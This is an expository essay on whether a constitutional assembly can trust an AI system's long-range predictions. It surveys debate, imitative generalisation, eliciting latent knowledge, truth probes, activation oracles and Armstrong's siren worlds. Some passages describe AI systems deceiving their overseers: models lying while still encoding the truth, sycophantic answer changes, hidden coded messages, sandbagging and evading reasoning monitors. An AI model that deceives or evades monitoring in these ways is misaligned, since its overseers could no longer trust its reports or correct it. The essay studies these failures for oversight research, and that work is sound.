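In a debate the assembly judges only one of the 20 claims. It would be right 95% of the time if someone picked that claim at random, but the original rules let the debaters pick it, and they want to win. Even if all 20 claims are true, there is a 64% chance that the assembly would wrongly reject at least one of them, and Bob will steer the debate to that claim if he can predict which one it is. Alice gains in the same way if she can choose among 20 arguments that each contain a different false claim, since there is a 64% chance that the assembly would accept at least one of the false claims.

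Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If most of the assembly's mistakes come from a single false belief, such as that armies always obey the law, they will cluster in arguments about armies. The chance of judging a whole chain correctly would then be higher than 36%, though never above 95%, and the assembly would judge arguments about armies less reliably.

Alice could try to replace the chain with many separate pieces of evidence, as in the drug example, so that her conclusion would hold even if a few of them were wrong. That works when there are 99 papers on the subject, but few countries have tried even parts of the draft.

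### Two error rates in every check

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) builds human mistakes into the theory. In its setting, one person asks one AI system for details and checks them. Each round has two error rates: the chance that a check would pass a false claim even if done properly, and the chance that the person does the check wrongly. The person accepts the claim after enough checks pass, and rejects it at the first failure or when the allotted rounds run out.

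The main example is an AI system's claim that a conference schedule has no clashes. The organiser picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random and checks it against the records. If there are any clashes, she has at least a 1/J chance of finding one, whatever the system tells her.

Suppose the first error rate is 45% and the second is 5% in every round, and the system always supplies the details the person needs. A false claim then has at most a 50% chance of surviving a round, and a true claim has at least a 95% chance.

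| Checks required | Chance of accepting a false claim, at most | Chance of accepting a true claim, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 5 | 3% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 36% |

More checks protect the person from false claims, but they also create more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. Splitting a hard check into easier ones helps only if each becomes easy enough to make up for the extra rounds. Zhang and colleagues note that this depends on the person's effort, expertise and fatigue.

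The assembly could use this method on the text of the draft, for example by checking random pairs of articles for contradictions. The method would not work on the claim about the war, because nobody knows the first error rate. In the schedule, that rate follows from a random choice among a known list of requirements, and there is no such list for surviving a war. The model also covers only statements with decidable truth values, and no known procedure decides whether the country would be richer under the draft than under the old constitution.

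### Misjudged debates in training

Developers would also use debates to train the systems, and a judge's mistakes can do more damage in training than in a single debate. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that earlier theory mostly assumes the debaters already know how the judge decides. In their model, the debaters have to learn this from one verdict at a time and never see the correct answers.

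Let d, the difficulty of a problem, be the number of wrong answers the best deterministic learner may have to give when the judge is always right. If the judge errs in k rounds, Lechner and colleagues prove that for some problems every learner gives a number of wrong answers proportional to dk. They also describe a method whose expected number of wrong answers is at most 16dk. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers apart from k false ones, the total is about k plus smaller terms. If k is 50 and the difficulty is 10 in both settings, the totals are about 500 with debate and 80 without it, ignoring constant factors.

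These are worst cases, and a real training run might go much better. But if the training includes questions like the one about the war, judges will probably misjudge some rounds, and nobody will find out later which ones.

Lechner and colleagues also question whether the debaters should be opponents. In one of their examples, opposed debaters can give wrong answers to half the questions for as long as training lasts, whereas cooperating ones make at most one mistake. Irving and colleagues rejected shared rewards because the systems might agree on statements that sound consistent but are false. Lechner and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the right answer, but the assembly could not confirm that its own advisers shared it.

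### Knowledge without an argument

Debate can check a system's knowledge only if the system can set it out as steps in an argument. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by learning patterns in data, and they think debate suits only the first kind. An experienced doctor may recognise an illness from having seen hundreds of cases, and be right to trust her judgement, without being able to derive the diagnosis for a patient. They think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write out their reasons in steps a layperson can verify.

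Lechner and colleagues suspect that an AI system's advantage over people lies largely in knowledge of the second kind. In the early theory of debate, AI systems could solve any problem in PSPACE, but Lechner and colleagues doubt that any physical computer could solve the hardest cases even in NP. When AI seems to solve such problems, as AlphaFold does when it predicts protein shapes, they think it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

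The same may be true of politics. A system that has learned from the histories of hundreds of states might correctly predict that the citizens' panels would survive a war, but have no argument for it that the assembly could check.

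## The case for letting people supply the assumptions behind the prediction

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes gives another example of knowledge that debate handles badly. Two debaters are working on a physics exercise. One has found that reasoning about energy usually gives the right answer, and the other has found the same about forces. Neither has an argument beyond experience, so a judge would have to go through all their practice problems to see who is right. Barnes would rather go through the data once and have AI write down the lessons in a form people can reuse.

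Christiano proposed this method in 2020 and called it learning the prior. A prior is what someone believes before seeing the data. Barnes calls the method imitative generalisation, because AI imitates how people extend what they know to new cases.

### Habits that nobody chose

Suppose developers train a neural network on thousands of political questions with known answers, then ask it about the draft. Many rules would give the right answers in training but different answers about the draft. The network's architecture and training method make it more likely to learn some of these rules than others. Researchers call these tendencies inductive biases. They serve as the network's prior, but nobody chose them for being good assumptions about politics.

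One rule that fits the training questions is to give whatever answer the trainers will mark as correct. Barnes points out that mistakes in the training data favour this rule. If the trainers have the wrong answer to 3 questions out of 100, a network that gives true answers scores 97, while one that predicts the trainers' answers scores 100. If the assembly asked about the draft, the second network would give the answer its trainers expected. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later exposition of the method, adds Christiano's argument that this rule may also be simpler to learn than the truth about things people cannot check.

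### Finding the right background material

Imitative generalisation looks for a text, z, that would help people make good predictions. For the constitution, z might contain rules for extending trends, estimates of how often legislatures renew expiring laws, and assumptions about how armies treat civilian authorities. The method has five steps:

1. AI proposes many candidate texts.
2. People judge how plausible each text is before they look at the data. This gives P(z).
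3. People take a text as true and say how likely it makes the known answer y to a past question x. This gives P(y | x, z), and they repeat it for other past questions.
4. AI searches for the text with the highest total score.
5. People read the winning text and use it to answer new questions.

The score is:

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

The sum covers all the past questions, but a person never has to consider more than one at a time. The sum is Bayes' rule in logarithms, so a text scores well if it was plausible to begin with and makes the known answers likely.

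People could not rate millions of texts on thousands of questions, so developers would train networks to imitate people's ratings. They would collect new ratings as the search reached new kinds of text. If there were also too many new questions, people would answer a random sample, and another network would predict their answers to the rest. That network would handle only questions drawn from the same pool as its training sample, so people would still make the step from familiar to unfamiliar questions. The assembly has one large question, which its members could answer themselves after reading z.

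Random sampling shows that an imitating network is accurate on average, but the sample can miss rare failures. A network that gave a disastrous answer once in 100,000 questions would probably pass a test on 1,000. *Notes on Learning the Prior* also warns that a network with aims of its own might imitate people only while that served those aims.

### Huskies on snow

Barnes explains the method with an example in which people label photographs of dogs by breed. The labellers know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart, and they have no reference books. They have a set of photographs with the correct breeds marked, in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. They need to label a new set, in which some huskies are on grass.

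An ordinary network might learn that a picture with a lot of white shows a husky. It would label every husky in the marked set correctly but miss the ones on grass. In imitative generalisation, z is a guide to labelling dogs. One guide might tell labellers to write "husky" when they see snow, and another to look for a grey, fluffy dog with pointed ears that resembles a wolf. Labellers would do equally well on the marked photographs with either guide. But people who know roughly what animals are would find it much more plausible that a breed depends on the dog than on the ground beneath it, so the guide about the dog scores higher. Labellers who use that guide recognise a husky on grass.

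The same thing can happen with the constitution. Suppose the records cover ten expiring laws. The legislature renewed six, which all had long titles and benefited an organised group. The other four, which had short titles and no organised supporters, lapsed. Legislatures renew laws that benefit organised groups according to one text, and laws with long titles according to another. Readers who assume either rule, allowing for exceptions, would give a 90% chance to each law's actual outcome.

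| | Organised groups | Long titles |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility before seeing the records | 10% | 0.1% |
| log P(z) | −2.3 | −6.9 |
| Fit to ten laws, 10 × log 0.9 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Total score | −3.4 | −8.0 |

The records do not favour either rule, so the choice between them depends on people's prior odds of 100 to 1. The choice matters for a new law that has a short title and benefits an organised group, because the rule about groups gives it a 90% chance of renewal and the rule about titles gives it 10%.

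More data can outweigh the prior. If the rule about titles gave a 95% chance to each actual outcome, it would gain log(0.95/0.9), or about 0.054, on the other rule with each law. It would still be far behind after ten laws but would move ahead after 86.

Using only the highest-scoring text can also make a prediction look too certain. If people had found the rule about titles half as plausible as the rule about groups, the rule about groups would still score highest, and its readers would give the new law a 90% chance. Weighting both rules by plausibility gives 63%. Barnes says the search should produce a distribution over hypotheses rather than a single best one, though *Notes on Learning the Prior* says it is hard to see how the published descriptions would do this. Keeping a distribution matters most far from the data, where rules that fit the data equally well can disagree widely.

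### Why a good explanation is not enough

It would be simpler to reward an AI system for accurate forecasts and penalise it for explanations that sound suspicious, but this wouldn't make the explanations match the reasoning behind the forecasts. The system could predict renewals from the length of the laws' titles but attribute them to organised groups. Its forecasts on the ten laws would be accurate and its explanation would sound sensible, but it would be wrong about the new law.

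In imitative generalisation, people rather than the system make the forecast, using z, an account of the records. This account scores well only if they can use it to get the known answers right, so a bad one scores poorly. Padding also lowers the score, because a statement that people find 90% plausible subtracts about 0.1 and adds nothing back unless it helps with some past question.

This protection is weaker for the draft. A false statement can still get through if it helps people with the records and misleads them only about a system of government that has no records. The search also favours texts that people overrate. If people badly overrate one text in a thousand, a search through a million texts will find about a thousand such texts, and their inflated ratings will help them win.

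### When people find the truth implausible

The method relies on people having a better prior than a neural network does. That seems right for dogs, because people have seen many animals, but no member of the assembly has lived under anything like the draft.

A bad prior does little harm when there is plenty of evidence. Suppose people give a true theory a one in a million chance and a false one a 10% chance, so they consider the true theory 100,000 times less likely. If the true theory gives each observed result a 90% chance and the false one gives it 50%, the true theory catches up after 20 results. Physicists who found quantum mechanics absurd could still come to accept it because they could keep doing experiments. The draft has produced no results, so if the members start with a mistaken belief about how citizens' panels behave, only evidence from other institutions can correct it.

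People can at least examine their own prior, and if they decide a network's habits suit the question better, they can adopt those instead. Rival parties could also rate the texts separately. If their winning texts led to different predictions, the assembly would know which assumptions to argue about, as it would with Manski's bounds. But agreement might only mean that both parties share a mistake.

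Researchers have tried parts of this. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), a language model proposes hypotheses in words, and the method weighs them by how well they fit the examples and by a prior fitted to people's judgements. The paper suggests that an ordinary language model does this kind of reasoning poorly on its own. This gives some support to combining AI search with a human prior, but learning a concept from a few examples is much easier than predicting sixty years of politics.

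*LaMPP* (2023) takes the prior from a language model instead of from people. For example, a system may know what individual objects look like but have no data on how they go together in rooms, so the language model estimates how plausible each arrangement is. This takes much less work than asking people, but it brings back the original worry because the assumptions now come from a network, although one that has learned from human writing.

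### Statements that have to be judged together

Judging a whole text is harder than judging its sentences. Suppose z contains 1,000 statements, each with a 99% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, if they are independent, but 99% if they all reword a single claim. A person who rated each statement separately could not tell these cases apart.

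In *learning the smooth prior*, Irving considers four versions of the claim that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, along with the claim that tomatoes are usually red. If each claim has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four husky claims are true is also about 90%, because they are nearly the same claim. Adding the tomato claim lowers the chance that all five are true to about 81%.

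These five statements are easy to sort into two groups and multiply, but a longer series may not be. A language model can produce a long series of sentences that starts with huskies and ends with tomatoes, with each sentence only slightly different from the one before, so that there is no obvious place to divide it into groups. *Notes on Learning the Prior* cites an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which a model produced similar series, though it sometimes jumped from a sentence to its opposite.

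Irving hopes that people could judge small sets of statements and combine the results. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that judging pairs is not enough. The events "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4" each have a 50% chance, and any two of them happen together 25% of the time. The same is true of "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "2 or 3". But all three events happen together 25% of the time in the first set and never in the second.

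A set of political claims can be contradictory even when any two of them are consistent. For example, the claims might be that most citizens own land, that most citizens work for the state, and that the law forbids state employees to own land. A person would notice the contradiction if the three claims were listed together, but might miss it if they were scattered through a library.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, suggested that debate could find the problem. Two debaters who disagreed about how plausible z was could use the halving method to narrow their dispute to a single sentence. Irving replied that the probability of that sentence can still depend on everything else in z, and that he could not picture a debate about this that people could judge.

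He also describes how a system could mislead people by overrating whatever is under discussion. Suppose there are 20 competing explanations of why a country became rich, and only one can be right. If a system gives each one a 10% chance when someone asks about it, the probabilities add up to 200%, but nobody will notice from one conversation. Irving thinks a working version of imitative generalisation would have an advantage over ordinary debate here, because it would have to estimate the total. It might also reveal contradictions between answers to different questions, such as advice on a stimulus that assumes supply responds strongly to prices and advice on the minimum wage that assumes it does not.

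Irving does not think the approximation has to be perfect. Computers round off numbers, but for some calculations engineers can prove that the errors stay within a limit that no adversary can exceed. He would like a similar safety margin for judgements based on small sets of statements. Nobody yet knows how large that margin would need to be.

### Background material too long to read

A few pages of background would be easier to judge, but someone who had read them might still make worse predictions than a person who had spent years studying the same data. Christiano therefore considered letting z be a whole library, with AI debaters quoting the relevant passages. This could work for a single prediction, such as one about expiring laws, which needs only a small part of the library, but judging how plausible the library is requires considering all of it.

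Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Barnes thinks that writing out everything AlphaFold has learned about proteins would be "horribly inefficient", and that people would not understand the result. A search for the best z could also easily settle on a text that tells people to copy the answers of a large neural network. Such a text could match every known answer, but the assembly would again be trusting the network's learned tendencies. To prevent this, people would have to rate the text as less plausible than any text that explained part of what the network had learned, and Barnes finds it unclear how to ensure that they would.

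A possible compromise is to make z a neural network with written notes on what its parts do. In the dog example, the notes might identify one part that responds to fur and another that responds to pointed ears. People would become suspicious if the part that recognised huskies depended only on the part that recognised snow. They could also test the notes by using them to label dogs. If a note described a boat detector as a pointed-ear detector, they would get the wrong answers.

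Christiano later moved away from the idea of a vast library and now expects z to resemble the structure of the network itself. Irving also thinks the method is likely to end up there. Searching for z would then be very close to interpretability research. Barnes told AXRP in 2021 that she and her colleagues had nothing in mind "that actually seems like it would work", though she thought the direction was right. She thinks the main difficulty is finding a form for z that AI can search as easily as a neural network and that people can still understand.

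## The case for reading out what the AI system knows

Imitative generalisation is meant to turn what a network has learned into text that people can use. A more direct approach is to leave the knowledge inside the system and train the system to answer questions about it. If the system that wrote the draft constitution has already worked out that the citizens' panels would collapse in a war, the assembly can find this out by asking, without repeating the reasoning, as long as the system answers truthfully.

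### The guarded diamond

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show if the system carried out a given plan. People watch the predicted videos, and the system looks for plans whose videos they would like. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow. In one of them, a thief puts a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond on its pedestal, then leaves with the real one. The video looks exactly as it would if the diamond were safe.

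The predictor had to take the screen into account to predict that video, so something in its computation represents the screen. Christiano and colleagues want to extract this latent knowledge with a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the answer were "no", we could reject the plan without understanding the trick.

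Assembly members who read the system's account of the country in sixty years are like the people watching the video. The system might correctly predict that regional divisions will shrink but leave out that the smaller regions will empty. A good reporter would reveal this if a member thought to ask.

### Two reporters with the same score

Developers can train a reporter only on cases where people know the answer, such as simple plans in which any tampering is obvious. Two very different reporters would do well on these. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond and describes it in human terms. A human simulator infers from the predicted video what a person watching it would conclude.

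| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief covers the camera clumsily and takes it | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake image | No | Yes |

People can label the cases in the top three rows correctly, and both reporters get them all right. The reporters differ only in the bottom row, where people would write "yes" and mark the direct translator wrong. As Barnes pointed out, mistakes like this favour a system that predicts its trainers' answers, which here is the human simulator. Even without mistakes, the two reporters have the same training loss, so the data don't determine which one the developers get.

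If the assembly asked a human simulator whether the panels would survive a war, it would get the answer its own members would reach after studying the draft, so the answer would sound sensible to them.

### Strategies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues propose a training strategy and then look for any plausible case in which it would produce a human simulator. If they find one, however unlikely, they drop the strategy. Their counterexamples therefore show that a strategy can fail, but not that it usually would.

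One strategy is to penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator needs a model of how people reason about the world, while a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. Suppose the model of human reasoning takes a million numbers and the dictionary takes 200,000, so the penalty favours the direct translator. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts differ more from ours. If the predictor represents the vault as a cloud of atoms, the rules for recognising a diamond might take five million numbers, and the penalty would favour the human simulator.

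Developers could also reward reporters that use only the predictor's early results. The predictor has to work out that a thief takes the diamond before it can work out everything the camera shows afterwards, and a human simulator needs the finished video. The counterexample is a careful thief who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. After the tampering, people will believe the diamond is safe whether or not the thief goes on to steal it, so a reporter can answer sooner by saying what people will believe than by waiting to learn whether the diamond is safe.

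The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and his co-authors worked on the problem, invited other people to propose solutions in early 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, the center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win a prize by overcoming all the counterexamples published so far. The center then described how each of the main winning approaches might still fail.

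One winning proposal penalised sudden changes of answer. In a series of thefts, the thief might raise the fake screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. Almost nothing about the theft changes between the last two attempts, but the human simulator switches from "no" to "yes". However, what the predictor's state represents may also change suddenly. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" is a tiny change to its state that greatly changes the world it describes, so an honest reporter would also have to change its answer suddenly.

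Many entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI system with some task, since true information tends to be useful. But a reporter could pass information in code through its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

Some entrants suggested training on the judgements of increasingly careful overseers and hoping that the pattern would extend to the truth. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a similar approach with language models. It conditions the model on the quality of the oversight during training, then asks for the answers an "ideal" evaluator would want. The Alignment Research Center's objection to the earlier proposals seems to apply here. No training label came from an ideal evaluator, so the model might learn to imitate a very careful evaluator who can still be fooled.

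### What a probe measures

Researchers who work with existing models usually accept methods that may fail in some conceivable case. The simplest is a linear probe. As a language model processes a statement, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe gives each number a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the statement is true:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

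Here h is the list of activations, and researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to statements they have labelled true or false. They usually measure success by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 for a probe that scores every false statement above every true one.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how early probes failed on simple negations, which suggested that they were detecting something that merely correlated with truth in their training data. More encouragingly, in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on exam questions than probes trained on the exam questions themselves.

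Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested how well such probes generalize. They trained probes on definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics, using activations from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. They then asked the model science questions, with and without a suggested answer from a user who claimed expertise. When the model changed its original answer to agree with the user, the probes detected this little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

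A probe trained on all the kinds of statement, including the flattering lies, did well on every kind. So the model's activations contained the information, and the narrower probes had missed it. But the assembly could not build such a probe for the draft, because training it would require examples in which someone knows that the system is telling the members what they want to hear about the draft.

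*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a small game that gives language models a secret number, 0 or 1, and rewards them for telling the truth to an ally and lying to a rival. With allies, the true number and the answer the model should give are always the same. A probe trained only on those conversations could therefore be detecting either one, much as a reporter trained on easy cases could be a direct translator or a human simulator. With rivals, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add to exactly 1.

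For one model that always deceived rivals, the probe's AUROC for truth was 0.006 on those conversations, almost perfectly backwards. When Jayabahu added rival conversations labelled with the true number to the training data, the new probe scored 1.000, so the model still encoded the true number while deceiving. But the game stated that number in the prompt, so the probe may only have found a copy of it. The new probe was also trained on about twice as many examples. Most people would consider remembering a number from the prompt a different kind of knowledge from a view about the next sixty years.

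What a model represents as true may be fragile. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typos, unusual word order and translation. They trained over 2,000 probes across ten models, fitting new probes to the altered statements so that poor results would reflect the model's knowledge and not an outdated probe. The less the wording resembled ordinary training text, the worse the probes separated true statements from false ones. This result concerns unusual wording, whereas someone could describe the draft in ordinary sentences. Still, if a model's knowledge of familiar facts depends on how people phrase them, it would be surprising if its knowledge of an unfamiliar society were much more reliable.

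### Finding the truth without labels

People cannot label the hardest questions, so some researchers try to find what a model treats as true without using any labels. Burns and colleagues proposed a method in 2022 that gives the model a claim and its opposite and looks for a probe that minimises:

(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probe's scores for the claim and its opposite. The left term is low when the two scores add up to about 1, and the right term is low when the probe confidently rejects either the claim or its opposite. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, while scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. A probe for truth would have a low total, but so would a probe for whatever the assembly's members already believe, since the members also accept one side and reject the other.

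Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have the model label a whole set of questions itself. Their algorithm searches for the labels with the highest score:

U = α × Σ log P(each label given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The constant α sets the weight of the first term. That term is high when the labels follow a pattern the model can detect, such as "these are the correct solutions". Subtracting contradictions rules out some trivial patterns, such as labelling everything true.

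On one task, the model had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Human labellers got 60% right. The algorithm got 80%, matching the result of training on the correct answers, so it drew out an ability that the labellers did not have. But Wen and colleagues also built a task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The algorithm did no better than chance on it, because it can only find patterns that are already prominent in the model, and this arbitrary one was not.

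Truth may not be the most prominent pattern either. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods, including some that train on easy questions with known answers. When they added a note to mathematics problems that some character agreed with a solution, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. They also tested whether the methods could identify the factually correct claims in a set of political claims rated by fact-checkers. Almost all the methods sorted the claims more by political leaning than by factual correctness, which gives an assembly asking about a constitution good reason to worry.

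### Asking another model, or the system itself

Each probe is trained for a single question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a language model to take in another model's activations and answer any question about them in ordinary language. They report that these oracles work on kinds of questions they weren't trained on, and match or beat other interpretability methods at auditing models.

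*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the usual training as a mix of conversations about activations, yes-or-no questions, and an exercise in which the oracle predicts the text before or after the activations. It finds problems with both the conversations and the prediction exercise, and proposes improving the conversations and using activations from several layers at once. An oracle could learn the prediction exercise by working out what text the model was reading, and then answer questions as a well-informed reader of that text would, which would make it another human simulator. The assembly would need a way to tell whether the oracle was describing the system's view of the draft or giving its own.

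Researchers can test such tools on models that hide something the researchers know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model, for example, wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The best technique was to write the beginning of a reply and let the model finish it, which often revealed the secret without any need to look inside the model.

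Other researchers train models to report honestly on themselves. *Split Personality Training* (2026) adds a persona to the model itself, so that the persona can draw directly on the model's internal states. It cites earlier findings that models explain their own computations better than other models do. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes training AI agents to report their own misbehaviour, then testing them in 15 settings where they might attack a system. It measured the chance that an attack would succeed undetected.

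| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |

These improvements are large, and the test tasks were much longer than the training tasks. But the developers could identify an attack when it happened, so they knew what an honest report would contain. Nobody knows this for a prediction about the draft.

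### Reading the written reasoning

Many language models reason in writing before they answer, and developers use other AI systems to scan this text for signs of misbehaviour. If the system wrote in its reasoning that the panels would probably collapse but assured the assembly that they would survive, a monitor could catch the difference.

Monitoring an AI system's written reasoning may be getting harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the written reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When the developers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled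 for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which calls the decrease "substantial".

Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide what it was doing. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals coded messages in ordinary text, and found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. The results therefore show that Astra can hide things better, but not that it usually does. OpenAI still concludes that developers need auditing methods beyond written reasoning, which would make probes and oracles more important.

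### When there is nothing to report

Even if all these difficulties disappeared, a perfect direct translator would tell the assembly only what the system believes about the draft, and that belief could be wrong. In the earlier example with two models that fit the same data, a direct translator would report 100 for one model and 136 for the other at x = 100. Each report would accurately give its model's prediction, but the assembly would still not know which to believe.

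The diamond is a much easier case. Christiano and colleagues list several signs that a system really knows a fact. Two of them are that the fact has observable effects and that some part of the system's computation tracks the fact and makes its predictions more accurate. The thief's screen meets these conditions because the predictor needs to track it to predict the video accurately. No part of the system has ever improved a prediction by tracking how this country fares under the draft, because nobody has tried the draft. Christiano and colleagues also limit their problem to plain facts and would leave the choice among outcomes to later generations.

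They do mention a possibility that would suit the assembly better. An AI system might make long-term predictions using principles of sociology that no person has thought of and that do not refer to what individual people want or believe. If those principles had proved accurate for many past societies, the system might know something important about the draft, and a direct translator would be very valuable. The assembly would still have to ask whether principles learned from past societies hold for a new kind of society.

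A system should report when it has no such knowledge, but present methods are poor at detecting this. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions, which are right or wrong, with political value statements, which they wanted the methods to score somewhere in the middle. They measured how much of the spread in the scores came from the mathematics. A figure of 50% would mean a method was as confident about the political statements as about the mathematics, and the figure was below 60% for every method without correct labels for these tasks. A probe could have a third option, "neither", alongside true and false, as in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), but somebody would still have to decide which statements about the draft belong there.

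A reliable "I do not know" would make the system's other answers more useful. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. If it instead declines 40 of them, and would have got only 16 of those right, it gets 54 of the remaining 60 right, or 90%. The assembly could then give more weight to the answers it received.

Knowing why a system is unsure would also help. A forecaster might give a policy a 50% chance of success because it has worked in 500 of 1,000 trials, or because nobody has ever tried it. A simple rule for updating, (successes + 1)/(trials + 2), gives 50% in both cases. If three new trials succeed, the estimate for the familiar policy hardly moves, while the estimate for the untried one rises to 80%. If the system reported that it was unsure about the draft because too little like it had been tried, the assembly would have a good reason to try expiring laws in one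 region or one area of law before voting on the whole constitution.

Even then, "I do not know" could come from a human simulator. Most people think nobody can predict a society sixty years ahead, so a system that had learned to say what people find reasonable would claim ignorance whether or not it knew the answer.

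## The case against choosing distant outcomes by inspecting them

Suppose every method so far worked as its supporters hope. The system correctly predicts what kind of society the draft would produce, reports it truthfully, and explains it so that the assembly's members fully understand it. Stuart Armstrong, who later helped devise the counterfactual oracle, argued in 2014 that people in this position could still choose disastrously. He was criticising plans in which an AI system searches possible futures for the one people like best when they inspect it.

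### Worlds built to pass inspection

Armstrong imagines an AI system that secretly wants to harm people. Its developers have confined it so that it can only design future worlds and show them to people, with a plan for creating each one. The controls keep it honest, and the plans work as described. People can explore a world for as long as they like, and nothing happens unless they approve. The system can choose only which world to show them.

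Armstrong thinks that is enough. People bring their values, questions and habits of following up first impressions to the inspection, but all of these together are far simpler than a whole future. Suppose 10,000 facts about the country in sixty years would matter to the assembly's members if they knew them, and they have time to ask about 500. A system that could predict their questions could look for a constitution under which the truthful answers to all 500 were excellent and the misery was somewhere in the other 9,500 facts.

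Armstrong calls a world like this a siren world. It might also change the inspector's values. In his description, the world looks strange and a little frightening at first, but exploring it is rewarding. The inspector resolves one doubt after another, feels that she is learning what a good life is, and ends up with values that make the world look wonderful.

The malicious designer is used only to help show that siren worlds are possible. If they are, a search through every possible future for the one people would rate highest could select a siren world even if no one intended harm. Armstrong concedes that good worlds may well outnumber siren worlds, because a siren world needs both misery and everything required to conceal it.

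Armstrong therefore adds a second danger, the marketing world, which need not hide anything terrible. It gets the highest rating because everything in it is designed to raise the rating. Happy people don't usually announce their happiness to possible observers, so a world where everyone does could outscore one where people are simply happy. Armstrong imagines two very capable AI systems competing on a scale they both know. One looks after happy people and lets them behave as they like, while the other operates lifelike puppets that do whatever the scale rewards, and he expects the second to score higher.

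A marketing constitution might have schools teach children to praise the citizens' panels, and spend money on town squares instead of much-needed drains. An accurate description of the squares and the children would impress the assembly. Adding layers of inspection would help less than one might expect. If the members read a summary, run an automated check and then examine the society themselves, the search will favour constitutions that do well at all three. Experiments can measure how easily a persuasive account misleads real evaluators, but Armstrong's argument requires only that some possible world would fool them.

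### The best-looking of a hundred

A weaker version of this problem appears even when nobody designs the proposals and the judges are unbiased. Smith and Winkler named it in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose a judge scores several proposals that are all worth nothing, and her errors are as likely to be too high as too low. The proposal she scores highest will probably be one she overrated.

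*Optimizer's curse*, a reference page, quotes Smith and Winkler's example, in which the best of three proposals looks worth 0.85 on average. With 30 proposals, the best looks worth about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). The same calculation gives the other figures in this table.

| Worthless proposals | Apparent worth of the best, errors of 1 | Apparent worth of the best, errors of 3 |
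|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, and that the choice may still be good. If the judge's errors are equally large for every proposal, and she has no other reason to favour one, the proposal with the highest score is still her best bet, though she should expect to be disappointed. The disappointment is smaller when the proposals differ a lot in actual worth, a finding that still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their own figures.

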